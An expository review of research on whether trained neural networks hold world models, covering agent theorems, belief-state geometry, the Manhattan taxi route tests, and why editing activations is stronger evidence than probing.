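The method also works for imperfect agents. An agent that loses up to 0.05 points on average might switch anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, which puts p between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and weak causal links may become undetectable.

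The demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every change. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model. Othello-GPT's very low error rate was measured on games produced in the same way as its training data, so it doesn't show that the network meets the assumption.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a series of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The number of steps is its depth. An agent has failure rate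 δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all the transition probabilities. They obtain one by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.7, and the agent has to try ten times. It can aim for at most k successes or for more than k, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen.

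| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |

A perfect agent changes its choice at k = 7, so an outsider can estimate the probability as 7/10 without ever seeing the door. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the first action adds another. For an imperfect agent, the switch can happen some distance from the middle of the distribution. The error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

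|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the stiff door, this gives the following limits.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 2,001 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

So an agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must reflect the environment accurately. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, where a small absolute error can be larger than the event's probability.

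The theorem doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, no useful limits on the transition probabilities can be derived from even a perfect agent's choices. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state or that act partly at random, and it doesn't require the agent to be as general. Neither version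 applies directly to Othello-GPT, which predicts moves and can't be given a goal.

### Recoverable models and used models

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model. The policy specifies what the agent would do for every history and every goal. They say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

An enormous table listing a good action for each history and goal, like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, would meet the theorem's conditions, and the procedure would recover an accurate model from it. A model is recoverable if an outsider can compute it from what a system does, and used if the system stores it and relies on it in later computations. Both theorems by Richens and his colleagues show only that a model is recoverable.

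Richens and colleagues add that a network's activations determine its policy, so a capable enough agent's activations must encode the model too. This is true only in a loose sense. Estimating even one probability requires querying the agent with many different goals, and on each run the activations only have to determine the next action, so no single run has to contain the estimate. The theorem also doesn't provide the simple function that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires.

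Richens and colleagues also warn that reasoning from edits could be circular. They argue that expecting an agent to behave sensibly after someone edits its supposed world model comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This would be a serious problem if researchers assumed that the agent would behave consistently, but in an experiment they can observe whether it does, and the edit may fail.

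### Why optimal prediction needs beliefs

Computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, shows more about what a predictor has to store. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (1999) groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future, and calls these groups causal states. If a predictor's memory treated two pasts from different causal states as the same, its predictions would be wrong for at least one of them. An optimal predictor's memory must therefore distinguish all the causal states, and it needs no further distinctions. *Causal blankets* (2020) cautions that when we observe only part of a system, these states are causal only in the sense of being useful for prediction.

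For example, a hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A predictor sees only the tokens, so it can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with three states. In the state "zero" it emits 0 and moves to "one". In "one" it emits 1 and moves to "random". In "random" it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to "zero".

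If η is the current belief and x is the next token, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the process emits x and moves from one particular state to another. Suppose we start with a belief of 1/3 in each state and see a 1. The process can't have been in "zero". The probability that it was in "one" and emitted 1 is 1/3, and in that case it is now in "random". The probability that it was in "random" and emitted 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and in that case it is now in "zero". These add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 in "random" and 1/3 in "zero". The table shows this and some other cases.

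| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before any tokens, and again after 1, 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the chance of another 0 is 1/3 in the first case and zero in the second. A predictor that had kept only the next-token probabilities could not tell these cases apart. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward a network for representing more than the next token.

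In Othello the moves determine the board, so an ideal predictor is always certain of the state and its belief is just the board.

However, the theorem doesn't quite apply to transformers. A recurrent network has to carry everything it needs from one token to the next in a single memory, while a transformer can use attention to return to earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the presence of beliefs in a transformer's residual streams as a hypothesis. The beliefs also don't have to be readable by a linear probe. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts one such process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

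### Looking for beliefs in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and used linear regression to look for the beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using the regression, they found the same fractal in the network's final residual stream. The fractal became clearer during training and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

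In Mess3, though, the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. A network that represented only its own output would give the same picture, so this result fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for an "emergent" model. A better test is a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-token probabilities. The regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together.

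In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited the activations of the same Mess3 network, which Shai and colleagues hadn't done. They changed the activations to represent a chosen belief and compared the network's output with the probabilities implied by that belief. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| How they found the directions to edit | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the edit |
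|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Linear probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for edits that work | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the belief most accurately, but edits based on it hardly affected the output. It relied on directions in which the activations barely vary and which the network doesn't use. The other two methods found directions that control the output. But the edits were made just before the output, and in Mess3 they can't distinguish a belief from the next-token probabilities. They therefore don't show that the network uses a belief to compute later beliefs.

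*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers trained on data from interacting agents. Replacing the network's beliefs about an agent with those from a different sequence made it predict that sequence's next token almost as well as it normally predicts the next token of its input. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorising particular cases.

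Real networks are not optimal predictors, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what a merely good predictor stores. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that networks first represent the parts of a process as if they were independent, even when they aren't, and only later add the missing detail. This approximation saves a lot of space. Ten parts with two states each have 1,024 joint states, but ten numbers are enough to describe the beliefs about them if the parts are treated as independent. Othello-GPT could likewise represent the squares one by one in its 512 numbers, which are too few to hold a separate probability for every possible board.

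A good predictor might also ignore most of the past. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. On four representative processes, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last 4 to 11 tokens, so its accuracy alone couldn't show that it tracked beliefs. But linear probes recovered the beliefs from all six models, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). When the researchers patched and steered the part of the activations that carried the belief, predictions stayed about as accurate as before, but when they substituted an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse.

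## Accurate prediction without a coherent map

Trained networks are almost never perfect predictors, so the compression argument relies on the further assumption that a network with nearly perfect predictions has a nearly perfect model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this by training transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The correct model there is a street map, which they could compare with what the networks' outputs implied.

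### Street maps as automata

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token. In a street map, the states are intersections and the tokens are directions such as N or SW. If a street leads north from the taxi's current intersection, the token N moves the taxi to the intersection at the other end. If no street leads north, the move is invalid, and the automaton enters a reject state that it can never leave.

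Let L^W(q) be the set of valid continuations from state q, and L^m(s) the set of continuations that a network can generate after a sequence s. Vafa and colleagues say that the network recovers the automaton if

L^m(s) = L^W(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

They prove that a network does this if and only if, after every valid sequence, it gives nonzero probability to exactly the valid next tokens. This follows because a route is valid exactly when each of its turns is valid, so a network that is right about every turn is also right about every route. The converse holds because a single turn is a route of length one.

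The result concerns only outputs, so a lookup table could recover the map in this sense too.

### Why nearly exact prediction is different

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how little a small error rate guarantees. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns. They can use any column that isn't full, and they keep going until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column.

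Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ states, and in 1,000⁷ of them no column is full. The proportion with no full column is

(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 therefore predicts a valid move in over 99% of states, although it ignores the board. If the players choose at random, it also encodes each move in log₂ 7, or 2.8, bits until a column fills up, and a predictor that counted every disc could not use fewer.

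Different states can allow the same next moves. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states in the smallest automaton for a given set of valid sequences, some continuation is valid from one state and invalid from the other. But this continuation may be long. Suppose column 1 holds 996 discs on one board and 990 on another, and the other columns are half full on both. Both boards allow all seven moves. They differ only after four more discs in column 1, which fill it on the first board but leave room for a fifth on the second. A test that looks one move ahead can't detect whether a predictor has confused the two boards.

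### Testing longer continuations

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests around this idea. The sequence compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Since the state is the same, the network should allow the same continuations after both. (Here "compression" means treating different histories alike when they lead to the same state. It doesn't refer to storing data in fewer bits.)

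A real network gives every token some probability, so the researchers count a token as allowed if its probability is above 0.01. They sample 30 complete continuations after the first route, then check whether every token in them is also allowed after the second route. If even one is not, the pair scores zero.

The sequence distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. Precision is the proportion of continuations the network allows after only the first route that are actually valid after only that route. Recall is the proportion of continuations valid after only the first route that the network allows after only that route. The predictor that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all histories alike, so it would pass every compression test but have a distinction recall of zero.

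### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues generated routes in two ways between the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. They also generated random walks that did not use the ride data.

| Training routes | How they made them | Number of routes | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route for each ride | 2.9 million | 89 million |
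| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes after adding random delays to streets | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random turns from a random intersection | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

Each network received an origin and a destination and learned to predict the directions one by one, followed by a token that ends the ride. When Vafa and colleagues gave the networks new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible.

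The table compares these networks on the older tests, the new tests and rides with detours. In the detour rows, the researchers replaced each of the network's turns with a random legal turn at the probability shown. They always left a route to the destination.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
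| Sequence compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid rides, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid rides, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid rides, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. Shortest-path routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of rides would include one. Roughly that proportion failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The network could find shortest routes extremely well, but mostly from positions that a driver following a shortest route would reach.

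The random-walk network coped far better. Even so, with a 75% chance at each turn that the researchers would force the legal move it considered least likely, only 51% of its rides were valid. (On Othello, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for sequence compression, and one trained on championship games scored zero.)

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 routes and added the true street wherever a turn was legal. At an illegal turn, they added a false street, choosing the one that allowed the largest number of the turns that followed. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Even with the false streets, 1,987 of the routes could not fit on the map.

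To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, the researchers took valid routes and changed turns at random to match the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, which rules out isolated, random errors as the explanation. The network could still have the right map but sometimes track its position on it incorrectly, since those errors would follow a pattern.

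### How much the scores depend on the test

A network can have a compression score of 0.50 even if much less than half of its map is wrong. If the 30 continuations average 50 turns each, every pair has to pass 1,500 checks. If failures were independent, a network that failed about one check in 2,200 would score 0.50. When the test covered only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%.

The scores also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the random-walk network's compression score from 0.46 to 0.79, with a distinction recall of 0.97. At 0.000001, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network allowed too many invalid turns. Vafa and colleagues found no threshold at which any network did well on every measure. The shortest-path networks did badly on distinction at every threshold.

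Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by searching for a legal sequence after which a network's top prediction is illegal. In chess, they used an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Their networks trained on large datasets made legal predictions at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in nearly 40% of games, and in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. The gap between ordinary accuracy and reliability therefore appears in chess as well as taxi routes, and doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

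### More varied data and longer training

A defender of the compression argument can accept all these results and reply that the networks hadn't predicted well enough. Exact prediction does imply recovery, so the errors should disappear as training approaches it. But exact prediction may be hard to reach. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) proves that learning an automaton can be computationally hard even if the training data list every valid next token at every step, which is far more information than a taxi route provides. This result concerns the general case, and Manhattan may be much easier to learn.

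The defender's best evidence is the network trained on random walks. Shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network can predict them without learning much of the map. Random walks include wrong turns. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa makes the same point about Othello, where players who choose moves at random make the bad moves that champions avoid.

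Later work supports this emphasis on data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks for 30 passes through the shortest-path routes. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of only 0.108. Their best alternative, which trained the network to predict eight tokens ahead and to keep these predictions consistent with its later activations, raised the score only to 0.143. It raised the share of valid rides with 1% detours from 69% to 73%. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that a network trained on shortest paths recovered from disturbances mainly where its training routes had often turned.

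Longer training seems to help more when the data are varied. Vafa and colleagues had trained on the random walks for only one pass. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving after one pass and trained for six. Ordinary training then gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of rides were valid with 75% random detours. When they also trained the network to predict its next activations from its current ones and the next token, these figures rose to 0.71 and 95%, and its reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors. These are substantial improvements on 0.50 and 74%, but the networks still hadn't recovered the automaton.

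More data also helped in chess. Against an opponent that moved at random, a network trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of games. Training on 10 million reduced this to 67%.

None of these results measure what current frontier models can do. Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real world use scientists warn* attributed the taxi results to models like GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the taxi networks were small transformers trained from scratch only on routes. Vafa and colleagues did test eight language models, including GPT-4, on a different task, puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. All eight models are now far behind the best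 available.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether language models, including newer ones, can use a set of states and connections that they have to work out from the prompt. Many of the frontier reasoning models did markedly better than models with public weights but didn't completely solve the task.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the 1.5-billion-weight network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the closest average. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also trained linear probes to predict where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi didn't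 take. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections excluded from their training, so the activations contained information about streets as well as positions.

Next they tested whether the network used this information. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the activations to represent another intersection one move from the destination in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct move from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

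The network's routes implied a strange map because the network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only there. Many such mix-ups don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations.

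The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary held-out rides and 5.4% on rides like the ones used to reconstruct the map, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the streets.

This also changes how we should interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes represented the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still almost always represented the same intersection for both routes.

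Finally, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. This raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Losing track of the taxi therefore explains a good part of the problem, but almost a third of pairs still failed the compression test.

These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, who defined recovery by the routes a network can generate. By that standard, the random-walk network hasn't recovered Manhattan's street map. But its activations contain an accurate map that affects its choices, so incoherent outputs alone don't show that a network lacks a world model.

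In the smaller of the networks trained on shortest paths, the method of closest averages reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe had been right 91% of the time, so how well the position can be read depends heavily on the probe and the measure of success. The edits gave a clearer result, working in more than half of the test cases for only 14.9% of intersections, compared with 94.0% in the random-walk network.

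## Why editing internal states is thought to be stronger evidence

In the taxi experiments, linear probes could identify the taxi's current intersection fairly well in every network, but editing the internal representation of its position worked reliably in only some. A much smaller example shows why many researchers give more weight to the edits.

Suppose a lamp is initially off, and every press of a button switches it on or off. Two networks each receive a list of events, such as press, wait, press, press, and must report whether the lamp is on at the end. Network A stores one bit, 0 for off and 1 for on. It flips the bit at every press and reads it to answer. Network B stores and updates the same bit but never reads it. Instead, it counts the presses in the whole list and answers "on" if the number is odd.

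After the sequence press, wait, press, press, the lamp is on and both networks have stored a 1. Suppose we change that 1 to a 0 just before they answer.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the edit | on | on |
| Code length of the answer | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Accuracy of a probe for the bit | 100% | 100% |
| Answer after changing the bit to 0 | off | on |

Only editing the internal states distinguishes the two networks. Their outputs can't, because both networks give the same answer to every possible list, and a probe can't either.

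We could also make the edit earlier. After press, wait, press, the lamp is off. If we change A's bit from 0 to 1 here and then let A process the last press, it should switch the bit back to 0 and answer "off", although the real lamp is on. This would test whether A both updates and reads the stored state.

The edit to B shows that B doesn't use this bit. B might still represent the lamp in some other way, such as by a count of the presses, which also determines whether the lamp is on. To find out, we would have to locate that count and edit it.

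### What a probe can and can't show

As Network B illustrates, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A probe may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers who studied language had run into both problems before Othello-GPT existed.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that keeps a running memory as it reads, with an untrained one with random weights. Probes predicted each word's part of speech and a much finer set of grammatical labels. The untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer labels.

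When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences, however, the untrained network did worse than all the trained ones, and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most common label. Their explanation is that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which labels. Further tests supported this, since neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained network than from any trained one. So training had made the grammar easier to recover, but a probe with plenty of data could fail to show the difference.

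Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on the probe instead of the network. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

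On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have got most of that accuracy by memorising words. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a network seems to represent a property best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

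The control-task method assumes that a network's activations do not help a probe learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after finding that a probing method that looked trustworthy on other tests scored 74.5% on a control task. An activation that preserves a word's identity makes any label attached to that word easier to learn, so a high control score is not due entirely to the probe.

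Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them for probes that predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer in another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

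No control of this kind would reveal that Network B ignores its bit. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that trained networks can carry information their task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe of one of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the training data included both tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy in a similar test fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

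In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about a chosen property from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

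| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

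Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. They removed the information in the last layer, and suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. These results are for words that BERT could see. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

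### Setting a value and observing it

The reasoning behind these experiments comes from a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. On this account, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y, or the probability of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains it with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the reading on a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. But if someone moves the needle by hand, a storm becomes no more likely. In Pearl's notation, where do(X = x) means that someone has set X to x,

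P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm), but

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm).

The stored bit in Network B is like the barometer. The presses determine both the bit and the answer, so the bit predicts the answer perfectly without affecting it. An edit sets the bit rather than just observing it, as a probe does.

We may be unable to distinguish two causal structures by observation alone, however much data we collect. Suppose we always find that Y = 2X and Z = 3X. Z might be produced directly by X, or it might be the sum of X and Y, which also comes to 3X. Both explanations fit every observation, but if X is 1 and we force Y to be 0, Z will be 3 under the first and 1 under the second.

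Under Woodward's conditions, a proper intervention on X can affect Y only through X. Giving a patient a drug can fail this condition, because it may help through the placebo effect even if the drug itself does nothing. The intervention must also completely replace whatever normally sets X, be independent of the other causes of Y, and leave those causes unchanged.

Researchers can meet most of these conditions far more easily in a neural network than in medicine. They can run the same input twice, change a few activations in one run, and keep everything else identical up to that point. It is harder to ensure that the edit affects the output only through the representation in question, because the same activations often encode several things at once. An edit meant to change the lamp may also change something else.

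### Deleting, swapping and writing

Researchers use the word "intervention" for edits that test quite different things. The simplest is deletion, as in amnesic probing. If we replaced A's bit with 0.5, its answers would become unreliable, which would show that A needs something at that location. It wouldn't show that the bit stands for the lamp, because A would also fail if the number were some constant that it needed to give any answer at all. Deletion can also be drastic. To remove the detailed part of speech, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random already cost over 37 percentage points. (When they supplied the correct part of speech again and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing information did account for much of the damage.)

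In a swap, researchers run the network on one input, save some of its activations, and insert them into a run on another input. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If inserting activations from "The capital of France is" changes the answer to "Paris", those activations contain something that affects the answer. But a swap copies everything in those activations, so they might represent France or already represent the word "Paris".

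The third option is to change the activations so that they represent a counterfactual state the researcher has chosen. The researcher can then predict what the network should do if it uses the representation. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that edits BERT's representation of whether a word lies inside a relative clause. If BERT uses this information as linguists would expect, changing it one way should produce more errors in matching verbs to their subjects, and changing it the other way should produce fewer. If the experiment deleted the information instead, the researcher could predict only that BERT would get worse.

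Editing an internal state gives the most specific prediction when there are many possible outputs. In the lamp example, a network that answered at random after the edit would be right half the time. In Othello, suppose that 31 squares are empty and that changing the colour of one disc on the board the network is thought to represent would leave a particular set of eight moves legal. There are 7,888,725 ways to choose eight squares out of 31, so a network that guessed would be very unlikely to produce the right set. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because most legal moves may stay legal when one disc changes, and a network that ignored the edit would get those right, so a fair test has to concentrate on the moves that should change.

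The chosen board can also be one that no real game could produce. The network can't have memorised the right answer for such a board, but the edit may create off-distribution activations, unlike any that occur on ordinary inputs, and the resulting behaviour may be hard to interpret. Swaps are less prone to this problem because they insert activations that the network produced itself, although the combination with the rest of the run may still be unusual.

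### How much each result should change our minds

We can compare these kinds of evidence using likelihood ratios. Suppose we want to decide between two hypotheses about a network. On the first, it uses its representation of the state, as A does. On the second, the same representation is present but unused, as in B. The likelihood ratio of a result is

P(result | used) / P(result | unused),

and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

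The probabilities in the table below are invented for illustration. Each row starts from a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the network uses the representation.

| Result | Probability if used | Probability if unused | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network predicts accurately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| A probe reads the state accurately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
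| Deletion makes the output worse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| A swap changes the output as expected | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Writing a chosen state gives the output that it implies | 0.7 | 0.02 | 35 | 90% |

The first two results don't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both guarantee them. Deletion has a low likelihood ratio because removing parts of a network can do damage for many reasons. Writing in a new state has a high ratio because editing an unused representation would almost never produce the specific output the researcher calculated, since it could do so only through a side effect.

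A failed edit is less informative than a successful one, because the researcher may have edited the wrong layer or missed a second copy of the information. With these numbers, a failed edit has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.98, or about 0.31, which lowers the chance from 20% to 7%.

These ratios depend on which hypotheses we compare. If the rival hypothesis were that the network guesses from the frequency of each answer, accurate prediction would have a very high ratio, and the compression argument is strongest against this rival. But if a collection of heuristics had a 0.3 chance of responding correctly to the written state, the ratio in the last row would fall from 35 to about 2.3. People who hold the third view can therefore accept that an edit worked and still ask for more evidence.

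### Conditions for a causal world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg put the requirement that a network uses its world model into the notation of their definition. There, f₂ is the part of the network that turns the activations Z into the output, and g is the simple function that reads the model M from Z. They call a world model causally complete if there is a function φ₂ from M to the output such that

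φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z)

for the activations z. In other words, once we know what the model contains, we know the output, and nothing else in the activations makes a difference. In Network A, φ₂ just turns 0 into "off" and 1 into "on".

Network B also meets this condition on ordinary inputs, because its bit always agrees with its answer. The equation fails only for combinations that B never produces on its own, such as a bit of 0 with three presses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore advise testing the condition on activations that real inputs don't produce, which an edit can create.

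They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT, though it may be possible in networks trained on small artificial tasks. Their weaker condition concerns only one aspect of the output. If h is a function that picks out this aspect, the condition is

φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)).

The aspect also has to vary across inputs. Otherwise an h that gives the same result for every output would trivially satisfy the condition.

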